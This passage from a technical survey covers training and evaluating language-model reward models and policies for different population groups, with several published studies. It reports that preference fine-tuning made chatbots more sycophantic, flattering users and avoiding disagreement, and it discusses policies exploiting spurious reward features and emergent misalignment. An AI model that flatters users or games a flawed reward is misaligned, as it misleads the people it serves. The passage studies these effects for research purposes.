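When a scalar reward underlies the group's choices, the log-odds that a response r beats the reference equal the reward of r minus the reward of the reference. The reference's reward is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it doesn't affect the optimum. A response that beats the reference 80 per cent of the time gets a reward of 1.39, and one that beats it 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The reference should be similar in quality to the samples, since a very bad one would lose to all of them and the classifier's small errors would decide the ranking. Song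 and colleagues describe a method that uses one of the samples as the reference, and point out that its developers didn't measure how much accuracy this loses.

The alternative is to reward each response with its win rate against other samples for the same prompt. An average over several opponents depends less on any one of them, but takes more comparisons. With eight samples per prompt, one system that Song and colleagues tested compares each response with four others, for a total of 32 comparisons. Their own reward model is trained on pairs but scores responses one at a time, so it needs only eight scores. A language model trained on those scores also did better on exam questions than one trained on the comparisons, though exam questions have right answers and so don't measure preferences.

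Win rates within a batch always average 50 per cent, however good the policy becomes. To tell whether training is working, a developer has to compare the policy's responses with a fixed set, such as responses from the base model.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-ended Generation*, use a cheaper version for role-playing chatbots. They divide the samples at random into pairs and have a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge's preference changes with the order, they drop both responses from the update. Otherwise the loser gets −γ, where γ is a fixed number, and the winner gets

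γ × (length of the shortest winner) / (its own length).

Scoring eight samples takes eight calls to the judge. If the winners are 100 and 200 words long, they get rewards of γ and γ/2, respectively. The method then adds a bonus for responses that differ in meaning from the others, and turns the totals into advantages as GRPO does.

Cao and colleagues report better role-playing and about 30 per cent more distinct clusters of responses. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the judge represented no particular group of people. If a group's pair classifier were the judge, the length rule would need to be removed unless members prefer short replies. The diversity bonus might help a divided group by keeping the policy from always producing the response the majority prefers.

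Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, also train on comparisons instead of exact rewards, and report good results with reward models of varying size and quality. That robustness would be valuable for rewards learned from 20 judgements, but the "group" in their title is again a set of responses rather than people.

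### Separate policies, a shared policy, or no reward model

The most direct way to serve several groups is to fine-tune a separate policy for each. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so policies for 22 groups would need about 308 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation greatly reduces the storage needed by keeping the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional weights for each group.

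A conditioned policy is a single model that receives information about the group along with the prompt. The information can be a name, such as "Brazil", or a few of the group's judgements. Data from one group can improve the policy's responses for groups with similar tastes. A name works best for groups that appeared in training, and given the name of a new group, the policy may rely on stereotypes. If the policy has been trained to use judgements, the developer can add a group by supplying some of its judgements, without retraining.

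Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The formula for π* implies that

r_g(q, r) = β log(π*(r | q)/π₀(r | q)) + β log Z(q),

and Z(q) cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(winner | q)/π₀(winner | q)) − β log(π(loser | q)/π₀(loser | q))).

The policy then acts as its own reward model. In the earlier example, a policy that has raised the probability of the spiritual reply from 10 to 86 per cent has a difference of 2 inside σ, so it predicts that 88 per cent of believers prefer that reply. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and PPO lead to the same policy.

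| | Judgements needed | Storage | To add a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies trained on a group reward | Enough to learn or adapt the reward | One model or adapter per group | Adapt the reward, then train |
| One policy conditioned on a name | Many, spread over the groups | One model | Usually train again |
| One policy conditioned on examples | Many for training, a few from the new group | One model | Add its examples to the prompt |
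| Separate policies trained with DPO | Many pairs from each group | One model or adapter per group | Collect pairs, then train |

DPO is simpler and needs less memory than PPO, but it learns only from labelled pairs. A group reward model can score any number of new responses, which matters when the group has supplied only 20 judgements. Developers could use the reward model to label thousands of pairs of base-model responses, then run DPO on those pairs. This would also work with pair classifiers, which can't score single responses. However, any mistakes the reward model makes would end up in the labels.

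### One policy for several groups

Sometimes everyone has to get the same policy, for instance because the chatbot doesn't know which group a user belongs to. The developer must then decide how to combine the groups' rewards. One option is to maximise the weighted average

Σ_g w_g E[r_g(q, r)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

which is the ordinary objective with the average of the groups' rewards as the reward. The weights w_g can follow the size of each group or be equal. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Shirali and colleagues show that the best single policy maximises average reward under certain conditions, but that finding it may require knowing who gave each judgement. Group reward models already use that information.

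Another option is the max-min objective, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

min_g E[r_g(q, r)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Suppose 70 per cent of users are believers and 30 per cent are secular, and each group's reward is its average rating from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Believers | Secular users | Average weighted by size | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual comfort | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
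| Neutral sympathy | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Practical advice on grief | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4 |

Weighting by size selects the spiritual reply, equal weights select the practical one, and protecting the worse-off group selects the neutral one.

The max-min objective can also favour a policy that chooses between replies at random. If the KL penalty is negligible, the best policy here gives the spiritual reply 37.5 per cent of the time and the practical one 62.5 per cent of the time, and never gives the neutral one. Its average rating is 5.125 in both groups, which is higher than the neutral reply's 5, but more than a third of grieving secular users get a reply that their group rates 2. A developer who wants to protect each user, and not just each group's average, should apply the max-min rule to individual replies.

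### How well protecting the worst-off group works

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the max-min objective for language models. Its method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best explains that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. Then, at each fine-tuning step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and makes a PPO update for that group.

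They tested this on pairs of groups with 40 simulated users each. GPT-4 made the users' judgements according to written preferences. The method sorted all the users correctly within about four rounds. When the training data had ten times as many users from one group as from the other, a pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred the fine-tuned model to the original. The first figure in each cell is for the group that became the majority in the uneven data.

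| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled reward, equal groups | Pooled reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The comparison with the last column unfairly favors the max-min method, because that method apparently learned its rewards from equal numbers of users. It gained 1 to 8 points over a pooled reward with equal groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are encouraging because they consistently favor the method, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

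Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the method protects a minority poorly when the minority has supplied little data. They repeated an experiment in which most simulated users liked positive film reviews and the rest liked short ones. The minority had to be about 20 per cent of the population before its results came close to the majority's. Below that share, its separate reward model was too inaccurate, so the policy was maximising a reward that didn't match the minority's preferences. They instead learn shared reward components from everyone and only the weights on those components from each group, which raised win rates by up to 20 per cent.

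They also prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is the most spread out over different responses. A group's ideal policy is spread out when the reward gaps between responses are small, which can happen because its members disagree or because its annotators were careless. The method may therefore focus on the most divided group instead of the one that the policy serves worst.

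Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), apply a worst-case rule to DPO. They minimise the largest of the groups' losses:

max_g (average DPO loss on group g's comparisons).

During training, each group has a weight that grows with its loss. In a simplified step, two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying their weights by e^0.9 and e^0.5, then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives new weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, so the first group counts for more in the next update.

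Ramesh and colleagues include the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer believers and secular users differently. Their method therefore tries to learn every group's preferences about equally well, rather than find a compromise between groups. They show that applying the worst-case rule to the reward objective instead would achieve nothing. When each group can have its own answers, improving one group's answers doesn't make another's worse, so the ordinary optimum is already the best for every group. The worst-case rule helps only because real models have limited data and capacity.

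Ramesh and colleagues tested the idea on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen other answer. They used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser, because DPO can push the winner's probability towards 1. The worst-case version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-performing country, and smaller differences between countries. The test involved no free text, like the original tests of Zhao and colleagues' module. Taking the most popular answer as the winner also hid how divided each country was.

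A group can have a high loss without being badly served. If its members are evenly split, its weight could keep rising without any benefit, as with Meta Reward Modeling. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the worst-case rule may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-case and average performance. In the ranking tasks of *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), an adaptive rule for combining group rewards protected the worst-served group better than always using the minimum, the average or the maximum.

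### Whether rewards can be compared between groups

The max-min rule assumes that a reward of 4 for believers is worse than a reward of 5 for secular users. If the rewards come from comparisons, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, nothing in the data supports this. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards fits its votes equally well, but it can change which reply the rule selects. For example, subtracting 4 from the secular users' rewards in the table of three replies changes them to −2, 1 and 3. Secular users are then the worst-off group whatever the policy does, and the rule selects the practical reply. If we instead add 6 to their original rewards, believers are always the worst-off group, and the rule selects the spiritual reply.

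Adding such constants does not change which reply has the highest average reward, but rescaling one group's rewards can. If the secular users' original rewards are halved to 1, 2.5 and 3.5, the spiritual reply replaces the practical one as the reply with the highest equal-weight average.

Developers can remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the average reward that each group gets from the base model. The max-min rule then maximises the gain of the group that has gained least from fine-tuning. That group may not be the worst off, because a group that the base model already serves well has less to gain. Developers can instead use each group's predicted win rate against the base model's responses. A win rate of 60 per cent predicts the same share of votes in every group, but it does not measure how much the votes matter to the people casting them.

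Ratings come closer than comparisons to measuring satisfaction, especially with anchor responses to check how each group uses the scale, but no measurement can prove that a 5 from one group represents as much satisfaction as a 5 from another. Wu and Bodhwani argue that weighting groups by population, weighting them equally and protecting the worst-off express different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice may need public participation or institutional justification. They apply the same argument to safety limits, which can suppress the preferences of some populations more than others.

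### Letting a jury vote

Voting avoids some of these comparisons. In Freedman's jury, each juror's reward model ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding a constant to a juror's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change that juror's ranking, so it can't affect the result.

A developer could sample several responses to each prompt, have the jury rank them, and use each response's average share of votes as its reward. With seven believers and three secular users on the jury, the spiritual, neutral and practical replies would get 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With five of each, the two groups' opposite rankings would give all three replies 0.5, so training would not favor any of them. The ratings do give a reason to choose, since believers rate the practical reply 3 points lower than the spiritual one and secular users rate it 5 points higher. Rankings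 discard the arbitrary rating scales, but also this information about how strongly each group prefers a reply.

The choice of voting rule matters most when the jury is diverse. Freedman simulated juries of 30 people with moral outlooks meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries from a single century elected the same response under all four voting rules she tried in seven of nine cases. Juries that mixed the centuries did so on only one of three questions. Choosing the jurors and the voting rule therefore replaces deciding how to weight the groups.

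Freedman suggests that a jury of reward models would be harder for a policy to exploit than a single one. Her experiments didn't test this, because they only selected among existing responses. The jurors' reward models can also share flaws, since they are weighted sums of the same few components. If one component wrongly favours responses that pile up religious phrases, every model that gives it positive weight will have the same flaw.

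## Testing whether the people concerned prefer the results

Members of a group care about the replies they get, but most studies of group and personalised reward models only check how well the model predicts people's judgements. A developer can test the system at three points:

| Test | What members judge | What the developer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Existing responses to new prompts | Predicted and actual vote shares, for the group's model and a pooled one |
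| Selection | The response that the reward model picks from n samples | The pick, a random sample and a pooled model's pick |
| Preference | Replies from the finished chatbot, with its identity hidden | The adapted chatbot, the original and a pooled version |

Prediction tests take the least effort because a developer can reuse the same judgements for every new reward model. Selection and preference tests need new judgements whenever the system changes, since a different reward model leads to different responses.

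### Why accurate predictions may not produce better replies

Accuracy on held-out pairs is an average over ordinary responses, while selection and fine-tuning favour responses with unusually high scores. The reward model in the earlier example wrongly scores 1 per cent of responses above everything else and scores the rest perfectly. It would be right on about 98 per cent of random pairs, because only 2 per cent of pairs include a wrongly scored response. The table compares it with a model that is right on 70 per cent of pairs and makes only ordinary random errors. The figures are the average appeal of the selected response, in standard deviations above a typical response.

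| Samples | 98% accurate, with rare large errors | 70% accurate, with ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 256 | −1.6 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning has the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture:

reward = α × (true acceptance) + (1 − α) × (spurious feature).

True acceptance is the chance that people find the response acceptable. The spurious feature earns credit in the training data without making a response more acceptable. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone asks about a tax return. Among believers, 80 per cent would accept a direct answer and 30 per cent would accept one full of religious language. The spurious feature is 0 for the direct answer and 1 for the religious one, so their rewards are 0.40 and 0.65. If the base model writes the religious version 10 per cent of the time,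 believers accept 75 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning lowers this to 72 per cent with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, and to 51 per cent with β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows in general that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

Raj's correction for rating habits made predicted ratings more accurate but didn't change the order of anyone's scores, so best-of-n sampling returns the same response with or without it. The correction may still matter for fine-tuning, which depends on the size of the rewards. In a PPO experiment on PRISM, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's divergence from its starting point reached 1.0, while the corrected reward did not.

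### How well accuracy predicts the final result

Researchers have measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of the policy trained on it, for both general and personalised reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Their experiments were synthetic, and the strength of the correlation depended on how they measured accuracy.

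The link looks just as weak for personalised models. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used rewards to guide a language model as it wrote. They ranked methods by the accuracy of their reward models and by the accuracy of the guided policies. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.08 to 0.31, so two methods chosen at random come in the same order in both only 54 to 66 per cent of the time. Some methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy had nearly identical policy accuracy.

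Rezk and colleagues also found that a method's ability to rank responses didn't predict the quality of the text it produced. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Word overlap is a poor substitute for asking users which text they prefer, but the result is a reason for developers to try the simpler method first.

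In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a prediction test that would forecast success better. For each of 2,830 users, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model picked the answer that met the criteria in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the subject.

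Zhao and colleagues' preference module was right 59, 67 and 68 per cent of the time in the three subjects, compared with 59, 58 and 61 per cent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. These results look better than those on PRISM, but the main tests left out users' profiles, so the gain probably doesn't come from adapting to each person.

To test how well accuracy on the benchmark predicts response quality, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to fine-tune a small language model with PPO. A larger language model then scored the results against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for fine-tuning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14.

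Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in use, but six models in random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The narrow margin of error they report for each model's accuracy doesn't make up for having only six models. The benchmark did better on measures that emphasise the top of the ranking, so it may help to find the best model, though that result comes from the same six models.

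None of these studies tested groups. Until someone does, held-out accuracy seems useful for rejecting reward models that are no better than a pooled one. Choosing among the rest requires group members to judge the responses themselves.

### Whose opinions existing reward models reflect

Developers often build group reward models on existing ones, so the original model's leanings may persist when a group has supplied little data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) measured such leanings in seven open reward models. Each model scored the answer options to survey questions, and Yang converted the scores into shares with a softmax and compared the shares with the answers of demographic groups.

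How well the models matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions built from PRISM, where 1 is a perfect match. The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. Across the 60 groups in OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and did worse for certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

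Some of this pattern may come from the method. If a reward model scores three options almost equally, the softmax gives each about a third. That is closer to the answers of a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 per cent than to those of one that splits 80, 15 and 5, even if the model favours neither group. Divided groups could therefore appear better represented than groups with strong shared views.

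Yang also tested whether the models rewarded stereotypes, for example by having them choose between sentences that described an Arab man as a pacifist or as a terrorist. One model preferred the stereotyped sentences for every demographic group, while several showed no clear preference, so a developer would need to check the particular reward model they plan to use.

Describing a group in the prompt did little to change how the models scored answers. Yang tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question and answer stating the person's group. Most models matched the target group better without any of these additions, and in some models the additions made stereotyped text more likely to score highest. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and the test used multiple-choice answers, so newer models may respond better to group descriptions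 when scoring free text.

Ma and colleagues similarly found that adding a user's past questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate, apparently because they hadn't been trained to use such information. Accuracy recovered when a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer.

### Whether traits and stated priorities help

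Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of using these ratings to predict which responses people would prefer. None detectably improved on a pooled model, which was right on 65.8 per cent of pairs in the main comparison. Adding participants' demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points.

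People who said they valued a quality gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. But ratings also depended heavily on features that weren't in the survey. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation got about 5.6 more points out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings.

Concrete requests were more informative about these features. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Written feedback like this improved accuracy only slightly, but it was the only gain whose confidence interval excluded zero. A developer collecting data from a group would probably learn more by asking members whether a particular reply was too long than by asking how much they value conciseness.

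Groups can have different preferences even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their individual choices. Suppose 80 per cent of believers and 65 per cent of secular users prefer the same reply. The best prediction for anyone in either group is that reply, so knowing their group doesn't improve accuracy. But for choosing a reply, only differences that change which one wins matter, and those differences do affect accuracy.

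### PRISM-X: asking the same people two years later

The most thorough preference test so far is *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries talk to four models whose identities were hidden:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama, fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
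- The personalised model also learned from PRISM preferences, but received ten extra input vectors representing the individual user.
- The prompted model was an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama with a description of the user in its prompt. The description contained either demographic details alone or these details with a summary of the person's earlier feedback.

The personalised model built each user's vectors by mixing a shared set of learned vectors, much as the shared-component methods build each person's reward.

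Each participant completed four trials: one on any subject, one on something related to their values, one on a controversial subject and one on emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw all four models' replies and chose their favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share choosing its first reply | Rating compared with the generic model |
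|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

If participants chose at random, they would pick each model 25 per cent of the time. Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing, which the original data did not cover. Participants' hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription ranked the four models in the same order.

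Personalisation added little to pooled fine-tuning. The personalised model was rated 1.46 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. Its lead in first choices was of borderline significance, and the final rankings did not differ significantly. When participants chose one of these two models' first replies, they chose the personalised model's 53 per cent of the time.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised. People who ask similar questions may like similar answers, so a model could learn to suit them from the questions alone. The prompted model's poor result should also be treated with caution, because the researchers used small open models and did not try to optimise the prompts.

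*PRISM-X* is only indirect evidence about group reward models, because it adapted models to individuals and used direct preference optimisation without an explicit reward model. A group supplies more data than one person, which should make its shared preferences easier to learn, but adapting to a group can't capture differences between its members. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

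#### Length and sycophancy

Participants tended to choose longer replies, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer ones. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25 per cent over the generic model's. The actual increases were 46 per cent for the personalised model and 31 per cent for the pooled one. The prompted model's shorter replies would lower its odds by about 18 per cent, and the actual decrease was 20 per cent.

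This rough calculation assumes that people chose replies because of their length, but longer replies may have contained more useful detail. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length themselves and got a similar result. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

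Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. A language model scored the conversations, and sycophancy rose by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models also acted more like a friend (up 0.63) and gave more specific answers (up 0.46).

Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits. After adjusting for length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for acting like a friend. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the models' behaviour gives about 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from friendliness. On these figures, the improvement came more from useful detail than from flattery, but fine-tuning increased both.

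#### What a group version would need

A group version of this experiment should include a chatbot adapted to a different group, because members may prefer their own group's chatbot only because its extra training improved it for everyone. Suppose believers prefer the believers' chatbot to the pooled one 58 per cent of the time. If secular users also prefer it 56 per cent of the time, most of the gain is not specific to believers, but if they prefer it only 42 per cent of the time, the developer has good evidence of successful adaptation. *PRISM-X* had no such comparison, since nobody talked to a model personalised for someone else.

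These tests need many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the developer needs about 780 independent judgements if the true preference is 55 per cent, and about 2,200 if it is 53 per cent. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 1,600 judgements from each. The developer would need more judgements in total if each person gave several.

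### What simulated users can and can't replace

Because real participants are expensive, many studies have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues repeated *PRISM-X* with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for an AI. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's own four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other version, it held the conversations itself before ranking the models.

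| Source of the prediction | How often it matched the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row is a realistic ceiling, because people's ratings and rankings don't always agree. Even when given the real conversations, GPT-4o scored only about a third of the way from chance to that ceiling.

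Yet the simulated users closely reproduced the four models' overall popularity, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99. The ranking differed only in the easier version, where the top two models swapped places. A simulator can match the totals while often getting individuals wrong, because individual errors can cancel out. For example, one that picked each person's favourite at random, in proportion to the first-choice shares, would reproduce the totals but match a given person's favourite only 26 per cent of the time.

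Matching the totals is therefore weak evidence that simulated believers and secular users differ in the way real ones do. The users GPT-4o simulated also resembled each other much more than real people did. They preferred generic policy debates, while only real users brought up some politically sensitive subjects and recent events. When one language model plays every member of a group, the members share its errors, and adding more members doesn't remove them.

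Some of the errors were unrelated to preferences. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best 44.9 per cent of the time and the model listed last as best only 7.2 per cent of the time, while real participants chose each position between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Simulated users were also far more sycophantic than real ones, which changed how the models behaved towards them.

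Much of the evidence for group methods comes from simulations, including the tests of max-min fine-tuning and of shared reward components with little minority data. These experiments can show whether an algorithm recovers preferences researchers built in, and how much data it needs, but not whether real groups have such clear preferences or would like the results. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple form of role-play, so better simulators may reduce the gap. Researchers would still need to check those simulators against real members of each group.

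A single profile for each group also hides disagreement within the group. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this by having a language model write several perspectives for each demographic group and predict survey answers from each one. On international survey questions, the predicted shares were 8 to 26 per cent closer to people's answers than those from an earlier method that used one model per community.

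Giving every demographic group equal weight worked better than weighting groups by population, partly because errors were larger for groups with more weight. Simulation therefore doesn't necessarily work best for the largest groups. Wu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that simulated members can judge free text.

### Harms that a preference test can miss

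Members may prefer a chatbot that is bad for them. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic replies reduce prosocial behaviour and that people can become emotionally attached to friend-like chatbots. Chatbots with these traits do well in a short test, which ends before any harm appears. In the study's conversations with real users, more sycophancy from either side also predicted more from the other in the next turn. Developers could follow members for weeks and ask whether the chatbot corrected their mistakes or helped with a decision, as well as whether they liked it.

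A group average can also hide stereotyping. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's users like replies that assume they are religious, and 30 per cent find the assumption insulting. The adapted chatbot would win 70 per cent of comparisons and pass the test. Reporting the lowest ratings and the results for subgroups would reveal the problem. Developers can also change only the group label on prompts where it should make no difference, such as a question about a tax form, and check whether the answer changes.

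Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on a person's past feedback may exaggerate that person's more extreme preferences. They suggest penalties during training that keep personalised rewards within acceptable limits. Keeping a group's reward close to the pooled one would serve the same purpose, but it would also make real differences harder to learn.

Some groups have preferences that harm other people. Members of an online forum might enjoy replies that insult an ethnic minority, and those replies would pass a test based only on members' ratings. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies a further risk called emergent misalignment, in which a reward model trained on harmful preferences in one narrow area also favours harmful responses in others. A safety check therefore needs to cover subjects outside the group's feedback.

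Cai and colleagues propose combining personalised rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe responses. In best-of-n sampling, the system would discard unsafe candidates before the group reward model ranks the others. Subtracting a penalty from the group reward is less reliable. If an insulting reply has a group reward of 5 and a respectful one has 1, the insulting reply still scores higher after a penalty of 3.

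A filter's mistakes then affect every group, and the filter may have its own leanings, as did the reward models that Yang tested. People from the groups that use the chatbot and from groups it might insult should therefore check what the filter blocks and what it lets through.

Developers must also decide how to assign users to groups. *PRISM-X* participants gave methods that ask people for their preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, based on usefulness, comfort and sense of control. They gave methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history 53. If users could choose a group's version of the chatbot, and switch it off, developers wouldn't have to guess someone's religion from their name or location.
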